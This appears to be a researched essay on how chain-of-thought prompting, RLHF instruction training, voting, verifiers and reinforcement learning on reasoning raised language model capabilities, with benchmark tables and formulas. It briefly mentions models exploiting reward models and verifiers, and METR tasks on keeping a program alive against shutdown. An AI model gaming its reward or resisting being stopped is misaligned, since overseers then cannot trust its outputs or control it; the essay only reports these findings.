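Wei and colleagues added measurements. They showed that one set of eight examples helped across many benchmarks, and compared models of different sizes. Research then grew quickly. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists more than 30 papers from 2022 on written reasoning and related methods. This growth fits either explanation, because much better models came out in the same months.

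### Why so few people picked it up

People who work on AI safety disagree about why chain of thought spread slowly between July 2020 and January 2022. In 2023, staff at Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that the idea had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that this had slowed AI down considerably. They said several people had told them the idea was kept from spreading. Once it became public, they said, laboratories trained their models to write out steps. The models became more useful and looked more impressive, which attracted money that paid for further progress.

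According to Christiano, few people had access to GPT-3, and prompting for written steps did not yet work very well, so those who saw it had little reason to share it. On this view, anyone building a model for mathematics would soon have tried written steps anyway, and the delay made almost no difference.

Secrecy does not fit the public record well, at least as a general explanation. Gwern described the trick on his widely read page about GPT-3, and *NN Inner Monologue* says that enthusiasts discussed it widely. The LessWrong post was public, and Reynolds and McDonell put a version into a paper. Some individuals may have kept quiet, but a researcher looking for the idea could still have found it. The interval was also shorter than "a few years", since the first paper by Wei and colleagues came about 18 months after the players' discovery.

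Later events give Conjecture's staff a better argument. Written steps did become a standard part of training, and *NN Inner Monologue* credits such training with large gains by 2023. But the staff's main early example was PaLM, whose best-known gains came from prompts alone, and Google did not present PaLM until April 2022. An earlier paper could have brought those gains forward only if it had also led Google to train PaLM sooner.

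Access explains part of the delay. OpenAI kept a waiting list for its API until November 2021, and most academics had no access to any other model of that size. But access doesn't explain Google's delay, since Google had its own 137-billion-parameter model by 2021. That leaves Christiano's other reason, that the trick worked poorly, and there is data on this.

### Gains that begin near 100 billion parameters

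The first version of the paper by Wei and colleagues tested Google models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. On four sets of easy word problems, larger models did better even when they answered directly, and writing out steps helped only a little. On the two harder sets, MultiArith and GSM8K, direct answers were almost equally bad at every size. A researcher who saw only those results would have concluded that larger models were no better at this kind of problem.

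Writing out the steps raised the 137-billion-parameter model's score from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith and from 6.3% to 14.8% on GSM8K, but lowered the smaller models' scores. Wei and colleagues checked 50 of the largest model's correct answers and found sound reasoning in 49. Ability had been improving with size all along, but the improvement showed only when the model wrote out its steps. Gwern calls this hidden scaling and puts the threshold at about 80 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues put it at about 100 billion.

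Neither threshold is precise, because the test included no model between 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, and the gains could have begun anywhere in between. The threshold may also be less abrupt than it looks, because a model has to get every step right to solve a problem. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80%, the share of four-step problems it solves rises from 6% to 41%.

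If chain-of-thought prompting needs a model with 80 billion parameters or more, it could not have worked on any model before GPT-3, so its discovery was delayed by at most the 20 months between OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and Wei and colleagues' paper. In that case, people who tried it on GPT-2, or on the smaller and cheaper versions of GPT-3, would have seen scores go down and given up.

In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues also tested GPT-3 "davinci", the name OpenAI had used for the 175-billion-parameter model since 2020. Its results were comparable to those of Google's model, which means roughly 15% on GSM8K with written steps. In the final version, GPT-3 scored 46.9% with steps. Its nominal size was the same, but OpenAI had by then trained it further, including to follow instructions. If davinci was the unchanged 2020 model, only the 15% had been available but unused for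 a year and a half, and most of the gain in the final version was not possible until OpenAI improved the model.

The improvement from about 6% to 15% was still worth having. With eight examples in its prompt and a calculator program correcting its arithmetic, the Google model reached 19.5%. That was slightly better than the 18% from a GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on 500 solved problems, also with a calculator. But a method that fails on five problems out of six is easy to dismiss as a curiosity, particularly for someone who wants to build a product.

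### What smaller models can do

Size matters less when a model learns to write steps in training. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, far below any proposed threshold. One learned to write a full solution before the answer and the other to give only the answer, and the one that wrote solutions did about four times as well. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) had PaLM write solutions and used them to fine-tune T5, a 2019 Google model whose largest version has 11 billion parameters.

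In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) elicited worked solutions without changing the prompt or the weights. A model normally begins its reply with the most probable token, which for a sum is often a number, and the number is often wrong. Wang and Zhou instead generated a reply from each of the ten or so most probable first tokens. Some of these, such as "I" or "We", led to a worked solution. The model also tended to be more confident in its final answer when it had written out steps, which gave them a way to pick out the good replies. They tried the method on Mistral 7B, among other models.

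| Model | Parameters | How the model came to write steps | GSM8K without steps | GSM8K with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, small version | 6 billion | fine-tuning on solutions by people | 5.2% | 20.6% |
| T5 | 11 billion | fine-tuning on solutions by PaLM | 8.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | trying several first tokens | about 10% | about 25% |
| Google's model, first version of Wei and colleagues | 137 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 6.3% | 14.8% |
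| GPT-3 after further training | 175 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a model trained on thousands of GSM8K problems has an advantage over one that has seen eight examples. Still, the three small models gained more from reasoning steps than the 137-billion-parameter model did, so the threshold applies to prompting a model that hasn't been trained on the task. The strongest version of the second explanation, that small networks can't reason in steps, is wrong.

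Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on labels and explanations from PaLM. On one benchmark it beat PaLM, which is about 700 times larger. But the small model used the explanations only in training and did not write out any steps when it answered, so the result is little evidence of what a model gains by writing out its reasoning.

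The most striking results came from reinforcement learning in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 to write long chains of thought, then taught much smaller models to imitate it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) took one of these smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and gave it more reinforcement learning for about $42 of computing time. Its score on a set of American competition problems rose from 63% to 70%, which no model of any size could have come close to in 2020.

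The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-2 could have done the same in 2019 if someone had known how. Dang and Ngo started from a model that had already been trained on solutions written by R1, a very large model. The starting model's earlier training had also included far more mathematics and code than GPT-2's. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and by then, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, training on written-out reasoning had become standard. A model trained on many worked solutions is better at producing them, and may write one without being asked. The small models of 2025 are the size of GPT-2, but they benefit from six years of improvements in training data, much of it written by larger models.

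Results from older models are stronger evidence here. T5 (2019) and the small GPT-3 (2020) both roughly tripled or quadrupled their scores when they learned to write steps. T5 learned from solutions written by PaLM, which did not exist in 2019. The small GPT-3 learned from solutions written by people, so that experiment did not depend on a larger model. The cleanest remaining test would be to run the reinforcement learning of 2025 on GPT-2 or T5, which none of these groups did. GPT-2's weights are public, but its context window is only 1,024 tokens, shorter than many of the chains that R1 writes.

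### Advances that need large computers

Two studies from 2025 sorted advances in AI by how much they depend on computing power, though both looked at improvements in pre-training, not prompts. In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues called an advance compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large training runs and compute-independent if it also helps in small ones. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and a better way of encoding each word's position as compute-independent. They tested several advances on a small copy of GPT-2. Together, the compute-independent ones improved it as much as 3.5 times more training compute would have. The compute-dependent ones did little or made it worse.

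Prompting for steps fits the compute-dependent group. It makes small models that haven't been fine-tuned on written solutions worse and large ones much better, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would have abandoned it. Fine-tuning on written solutions is closer to the other group, since it helped at 6 billion parameters.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 advances behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each advance. A group limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight modern chips, could have developed about half of them.

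On Barnett's measure, the compute needed to discover chain of thought looks either very small or very large, depending on whether training GPT-3 is counted. A player with a subscription to a game found it using at most a few billion billion operations, but the experiment needed GPT-3, which had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A limit on training compute at the level of GPT-2 would have prevented the discovery, because a model that small would not have shown the effect. Once someone has trained and shared a large model, a limit on researchers' own computers makes no difference.

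### How long the idea was missing

The three dates defined earlier help here: *M* for suitable models, *P* for publication, and *Q* for the publication that would otherwise have come.

For the modest gain on the original GPT-3, *M* is about June 2020. If a post by players counts as publication, *P* is July 2020 and the idea was missing for a month or so. If only a measured result in a research paper counts, *P* is January 2022 and the delay was about 19 months. The longer delay is the time the idea took to reach the research literature, and using it sooner would have raised the model's score on GSM8K from about 6% to about 15%.

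For the large gain, to around 50% on the same benchmark, *M* is early 2022, when the people who tested OpenAI's further-trained GPT-3 and Google's PaLM got access to them. Wei and colleagues had published by then, so the idea was already available.

Estimating *Q* takes more guesswork. Nye and colleagues had successfully trained models to write out their steps two months before Wei and colleagues' paper, and Cobbe and colleagues had done so a month before that. Reynolds and McDonell had nearly the same prompt that Kojima and colleagues would later use. Better models were arriving in spring 2022, so someone else would probably have measured the effect of prompting for steps by the middle of that year. That puts the counterfactual acceleration at less than half a year.

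Fine-tuning on solutions written by people has the longest gap. T5 came out in October 2019, and Cobbe and colleagues reported their results with the small GPT-3 in October 2021, so a model that could have benefited was available perhaps two years earlier. Ling and colleagues had published the idea in 2017, but nobody had yet paid for several thousand clean, step-by-step solutions to train on.

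## Training a model to follow instructions

OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT models on 27 January in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), one day before Wei and colleagues posted the first version of their chain-of-thought paper. The instruction training used for these models probably helped GPT-3 gain so much from written steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the training in full that March in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

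The training addressed the base model's tendency to continue a request instead of answering it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### Demonstrations, rankings and a reward

Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI's contractors wrote the first ones. OpenAI trained an early model on these and put it on a web page where customers could try it. Most of the later prompts came from requests that customers typed there, under a notice that OpenAI might train on them.

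OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for the human work. In the first stage, they wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. I'll call the result the supervised model.

In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient, because an order of four answers settles 6 pairwise comparisons and an order of nine settles 36. OpenAI then trained a reward model, a GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters that outputs a single number, to minimise the average of

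−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the answer the contractor preferred, *y*₂ the other answer and *r* the reward model's score. The function σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1 higher than another, the predicted probability that people will prefer it is 73%, and a difference of 2 corresponds to 88%.

Contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. The reward model predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors whose rankings it was trained on and 69.6% of choices by other contractors.

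In the third stage, the supervised model answered about 31,000 new prompts, many of them several times, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))] + γ E[log π(*z*)].

- π is the model in training, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*.
- π₀ is the supervised model, whose weights stay fixed.
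- β, which OpenAI set to 0.02, is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.
- *z* is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ, set to 27.8, is the weight on still predicting such passages well.
- E is an average, first over prompts and the model's own answers, then over passages.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like, and optimizing too hard for its score produces answers that score well but read badly. Suppose training makes an answer 1,000 times more probable than it was before. The penalty for that answer is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer's reward is higher by at least that much. When OpenAI varied β, people rated the models highest at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2.

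Without the last term, the objective has an exact solution, in which π(*y* | *x*) is proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Training therefore multiplies probabilities that the starting model already assigned, so an answer that starts with almost no probability gains little. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* uses this solution to argue that such training mostly elicits existing capabilities.

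But the argument needs a large β, and 0.02 is small. At that value, if one answer scores only 0.1 higher than another, so that people would prefer it barely more than half the time, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The formula describes unlimited training, but OpenAI stopped after 256,000 answers, and stopping then probably did as much as the penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

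### What people preferred and what the benchmarks measured

Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of the training, because GPT-3 received only the bare request. When GPT-3 also received a few-shot prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers spent an hour each, so two hours of prompt writing closed a noticeable part of the gap.

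In the best-known result, people preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI compared the two indirectly, by counting how often people preferred each one's output to that of the large supervised model. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and the ranking of the models barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

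It would be a mistake to conclude that the small model was the more capable one. About 57% of the customers' requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, where a model that attempts the task beats one that ignores it. On benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, the small model was far behind:

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion, without the γ term | InstructGPT, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion |
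|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next sentence) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or sorting) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

Instruction training lowered three of the four scores even for the large model. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax and added the γ term to reduce it. Raising β to 100 times its usual value did not fix the loss.

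Part of the remaining loss came from a change in how the model phrased its answers. With solved examples in the prompt, the large InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3, and the two were level on SQuADv2. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference, so a model that has learned to reply in helpful sentences may lose points for a correct answer.

The evidence on truthfulness is mixed. On tasks that required using only the text provided, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while its results section describes the improvement as "small but significant". The automatic scores show a much larger gain, from 25% to 69%, but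 according to the acknowledgements, two outside researchers pointed out that these scores overstated the improvement. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model had become better at following instructions, whether they asked for respectful or offensive text. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it discussed several theories.

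### What the training changed

InstructGPT has the same architecture and number of parameters as GPT-3. Its further training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. OpenAI reasoned that this was too little to teach the model much, so it must have "unlocked" abilities that were hard to reach by prompting. In support of this, InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, even though more than 96% of the data for the further training was in English.

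A more general version is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* proposed in 2023: pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and later training teaches it which style to answer in. Lambert, in his Interconnects essay, thinks the paper's observation is right but its conclusion is wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples do transform a model's style and its scores on chat tests, but that the gains often fail to carry over to harder tasks.

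*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the word "superficial" precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a target score on a task. A program here is anything that adapts the model. Pre-trained models could perform strongly on mathematics, translation or instruction following, but often only with a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough, about as much text as a long paragraph. By this measure, post-training makes a large difference even if it adds no new ability, because users can then ask for performance that previously only an engineer could extract.

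*Represented but misread* (2026) examined this change inside the network by studying whether models recognise their own writing. It found that from the middle layers onward, post-training mostly affected the positions after a text, where the model prepares its answer. The model's representation of the text itself changed little, as the hypothesis predicts. In some models, though, post-training reduced the information reaching the answer position, so it can also make an ability harder to use.

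Some skills are hard to add after pre-training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model that saw only error-free mathematics in pre-training could not easily learn to correct errors afterwards. Fine-tuning the whole network worked only when it lasted about as long as pre-training.

### METR's measurement of GPT-4

InstructGPT's raters judged single answers. In March 2024 METR measured how post-training affects agents, which must take many steps to finish a task. It compared gpt-4-base with the public GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, so that any difference in scores would come from post-training alone.

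The test had 195 tasks in 12 families:

| Task family | Tasks | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming puzzles | 9 | 11% |
| Copying a simple web game | 3 | 4% |
| Building a small web service | 6 | 7% |
| Repairing a faulty server | 17 | 7% |
| Making a voice clip with an online service | 2 | 2% |
| Keeping a program alive while another tries to stop it | 4 | 5% |
| Very easy hacking exercises | 2 | 2% |
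| A small machine-learning experiment | 1 | 1% |
| GAIA, questions for a general assistant | 49 | 20% |
| GPQA, difficult questions, with web access | 50 | 20% |
| Rough numerical estimates, without web access | 38 | 15% |
| Finding the best input to an unknown function | 14 | 6% |

If a task family had fewer than ten tasks, agents attempted each of its tasks three times, which tripled the weight of those tasks. Even so, question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and the agents' scores had stopped rising by that point.

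METR built four scaffolds. The first, "basic", read the model's text as commands and could run only Bash and Python. "Chat" used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. "All tools" added web browsing, file editing, image input and aids to structured reasoning. The last generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. InstructGPT also used a reward model trained on human ratings, but METR used its reward model to choose actions while the agent was working.

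With the basic scaffold, gpt-4-base succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 30% (±6). METR reports a gain of 26 points, which must come from unrounded figures. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's three improvements then raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38% (±6), but this further gain was not statistically significant.

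METR gives reasons why these figures may be too high. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent solved something. This removes tasks on which every agent would have scored zero, and so widens the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, including an example of how an agent behaves, and thought more work would probably have raised the 5%.

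Other choices may have made the figures too low. The tasks did not target dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have optimised less, leaving others more room to improve them. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed learning from examples but not reinforcement learning. METR also left obvious methods untried, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Finally, it developed its scaffolds for GPT-4 and mostly reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If this left GPT-3.5 Turbo under-elicited, the gap between the two models was smaller than measured, and the gains from elicitation were larger relative to it.

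I would trust the 5% figure least, because the basic scaffold requires the model to write commands in a set format, and a base model that drifts out of the format fails regardless of what it knows. The 25-point gain therefore combines better problem solving with better adherence to the format, and the study can't separate the two. METR's advice to fine-tune a model to follow instructions before judging what it can do still holds. The evidence is weaker for the inference that little remains to be gained after competent post-training. An 8-point gain with overlapping error bars could be nothing or substantial, and METR itself expected that a lot of room was left.

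### Base models and their successors, 2025 and 2026

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models with public weights to estimate the 98th percentile of post-trained scores at each level of pre-training compute. Base models scored close to that estimate on MMLU-Pro, a test mainly of knowledge, but well below it on hard mathematics and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions.

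Between the start and end of the data, the estimated best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, but from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better post-training could not make up for knowledge that a small model lacked. The comparison somewhat favours post-training, since it sets ordinary base models against the best of many attempts to improve them. Training data for the base models also improved over the period, so post-training doesn't explain all of the gain in mathematics.

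*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) found an even larger gap on questions of literary and linguistic analysis. Human graders gave a 14-billion-parameter base model from Mistral 2.5%, 37.8 points below a post-trained model of the same size. The gap was 26.6 points when GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. The base and post-trained models had different prompts and answer-length limits, so this comparison has the same weakness as METR's 5%.

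The gap between a base model and its post-trained version can nearly vanish when both get the same prompt. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gave seven base models and their post-trained versions written definitions of metrics and had them label 300 items. Post-training helped on metrics where the models were already making progress, but hardly at all where they were stuck. In the comparison at 32 billion parameters, the post-trained model did worse than its base model, even though the scoring favoured post-trained models by using their consensus as the answer key.

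Post-training, which trains a model to give the answers raters like best, can also make it worse at reflecting how much people disagree. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tested how well Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, could answer survey questions the way a population of people would. At every size, the base model's spread of answers was closer to the human one than the post-trained model's was, although the largest base model did poorly too.

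### Was the idea the bottleneck?

The case that nobody had thought of the method is weak here, though one could at least argue it for chain of thought. OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique" in 2022, and the method came from alignment research that was already several years old. According to Ouyang and colleagues, researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, on language models that continued text in a given style in 2019, and on summaries in 2020. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, and OpenAI offered customers a first version of InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, in January 2021. The overhang therefore lasted about seven months for the people who had both the model and the method.

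The method also did not need a very large model, unlike chain-of-thought prompting. The smallest InstructGPT was about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. But OpenAI could not have run exactly the same experiment in 2019, because the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the small InstructGPT started from a base model of the GPT-3 generation. A 2019 version would probably have been a GPT-2 that followed instructions but still had little knowledge or ability, and few people would have paid contractors to produce one.

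Raters and prompts seem to be the main constraint. In 2021 two groups trained models to follow instructions without either, by turning existing academic datasets into instructions. A Google team that included Jason Wei and Maarten Bosma of the chain-of-thought paper produced FLAN, and the other group produced T0. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each group's data, and the resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The academic data leaned towards classification and short questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

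OpenAI's advantage was a few dozen paid people and a product whose users supplied realistic requests. Other laboratories could afford to hire the people, but few had such a product. FLAN and T0 had shown by 2021 that instruction training worked, so I'd guess that without InstructGPT another group would have reached something similar within a year or so, perhaps with worse data.

Human raters may matter less now. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) draws abilities out of pre-trained models without human labels. On one task, predicting a blog author's gender, pre-trained models were far better than people, but neither commercial post-training nor prompts with human labels brought out their full ability. The method did no better than chance when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because a model told only to pick the better poem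 cannot guess that preference.

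## Choosing among many answers and training on reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, as Wei and colleagues first ran it, produces one answer per question. The program takes the most probable token at each position, so the same prompt always leads to the same chain. If the program instead draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, repeated runs give different chains, and some of them reach the right answer when the most probable chain doesn't. The developer then needs a way to choose among the answers. Developers later found that they could also train the model on the successful chains. The original change of prompt was free, but within a few years training on reasoning had become one of the larger costs of building an AI system.

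### Voting on the answer

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. One question asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if he first stopped after 20 miles and stopped again 15 miles before the end. PaLM's most probable chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, but two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

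The method needs no training and no labels. On GSM8K it raised the score of every model that Wang and colleagues tried:

| Model | Most probable chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

To see why voting works, suppose a model gets a question right in 60% of its samples. Suppose too that the samples are independent and that all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. With *n* samples, *n* being odd, the vote is right when more than half of them are, and the probability of that is

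Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

If each sample is independently correct 60% of the time, a majority will be correct 68% of the time with five samples, 75% with eleven and 90% with forty-one. Voting does better than this when wrong answers differ from one another, as they usually do. If no two of them match, two correct samples out of five are enough to win, and a vote of five succeeds at least 91% of the time.

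The calculation fails when errors are correlated, meaning that the model tends to make the same mistake in every sample. Suppose a model again averages 60% per sample on a test, but has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, where it usually gives one particular wrong answer. Voting over 41 samples gets almost all of the easier questions right and almost all of the harder ones wrong, so the score drops from 60% to about 50%. More samples can't help, because voting only finds the answer that the model gives most often.

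Real models fall between these cases. If Codex had had a 60% chance on every GSM8K question, forty votes would have taken it to about 90% or higher. It reached 78.0%, so on roughly a fifth of the questions its most common answer was wrong. (The comparison is rough, since 60.1% is the score of the most probable chain and not the average over samples.)

Voting also helped less when the samples were more alike. When LaMDA wrote only equations, which leave little room for variety, voting raised its score from 5.0% to 6.5%. Voting over the most probable chain from each of 40 shuffled orderings of the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt scored 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for voting over sampled chains. The model tended to get questions wrong when its chains disagreed, so the degree of agreement helps indicate whether an answer is right.

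Sampling forty chains takes forty times as much inference compute as sampling one, though Wang and colleagues found that five or ten gave most of the gain. The method also needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays, where even good answers to the same question differ.

### Scoring the candidates

A vote can't select a correct answer that the model gives only rarely. A verifier can, because it scores each candidate separately. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built theirs in three steps:

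1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on GSM8K's written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data, because with more passes its samples became too similar.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. They trained a separate GPT-3 model on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

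The generator wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and the program returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6 billion parameters in both the generator and the verifier, this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

Cobbe and colleagues also extrapolated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems by fine-tuning alone. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly eight million times smaller, and a verifier. The verifier accounts for only part of the difference, since the same model scored 68.2% without one. The rest came from training on a large set of problems and solutions that GPT-3.5 had written, which nobody could have produced in 2021.

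The 6-billion-parameter verifier's results improved as the number of candidates rose to 400 and then got worse, because a longer search turns up more wrong solutions that happen to score well. OpenAI penalised InstructGPT for moving too far from its starting point because of the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues reduced it by combining the verifier with majority voting. With 3,200 candidates, the best results came from taking the most common answer among the verifier's top 30 or so.

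The verifier may not have been checking the reasoning very closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggested to Cobbe and colleagues that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues. It was also trained on data in which a solution with flawed reasoning was labelled correct if it reached the right number. Later work addressed this by labelling each step.

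### Training on successful chains

Voting and verification use extra compute every time someone asks a question. A developer can instead sample many chains once, keep the good ones and train the model to produce chains like them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues did this in *STaR* (2022) with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" started with ten worked examples and a set of questions with known answers. GPT-J wrote a chain of thought for every question, and the chains that ended in a wrong answer were discarded. The original GPT-J was fine-tuned on the rest, the improved model wrote a new set of chains, and the process was repeated until the scores stopped rising. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions. GPT-J scored about 37% with worked examples in the prompt and 60% after fine-tuning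 to give answers directly. A model thirty times larger, also fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%.

The loop stalls when the remaining questions are too hard, because questions the model never gets right provide no chains to train on. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained on the chain as if the model had produced it without help.

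This procedure is close to reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the direction in which to adjust the weights is the average of

1[*ŷ* = *y*] × ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*, *r* | *x*),

where *x* is the question, *y* the true answer, *r* the chain the model wrote and *ŷ* the answer it reached. The first factor is 0 for a wrong answer, so wrong chains drop out, and the adjustment makes every chain that succeeded more probable. Filtering and fine-tuning do roughly the same thing in batches.

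No one showed what this could do at scale until two and a half years later, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but disclosed little about how. DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no human-written solutions. The prompt only asked the model to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. A program rewarded correct answers, which it checked against the known result for mathematics and with test cases for code, and gave a further reward for following the format. DeepSeek did not use a trained reward model for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

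The learning algorithm, called GRPO, samples 16 answers to each question and grades them against each other. Answer *i* gets the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable, with a limit on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the question. If the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one correct answer.

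R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting over several samples raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew longer throughout training. It came to use words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often, and "wait" became common only after about 8,000 updates.

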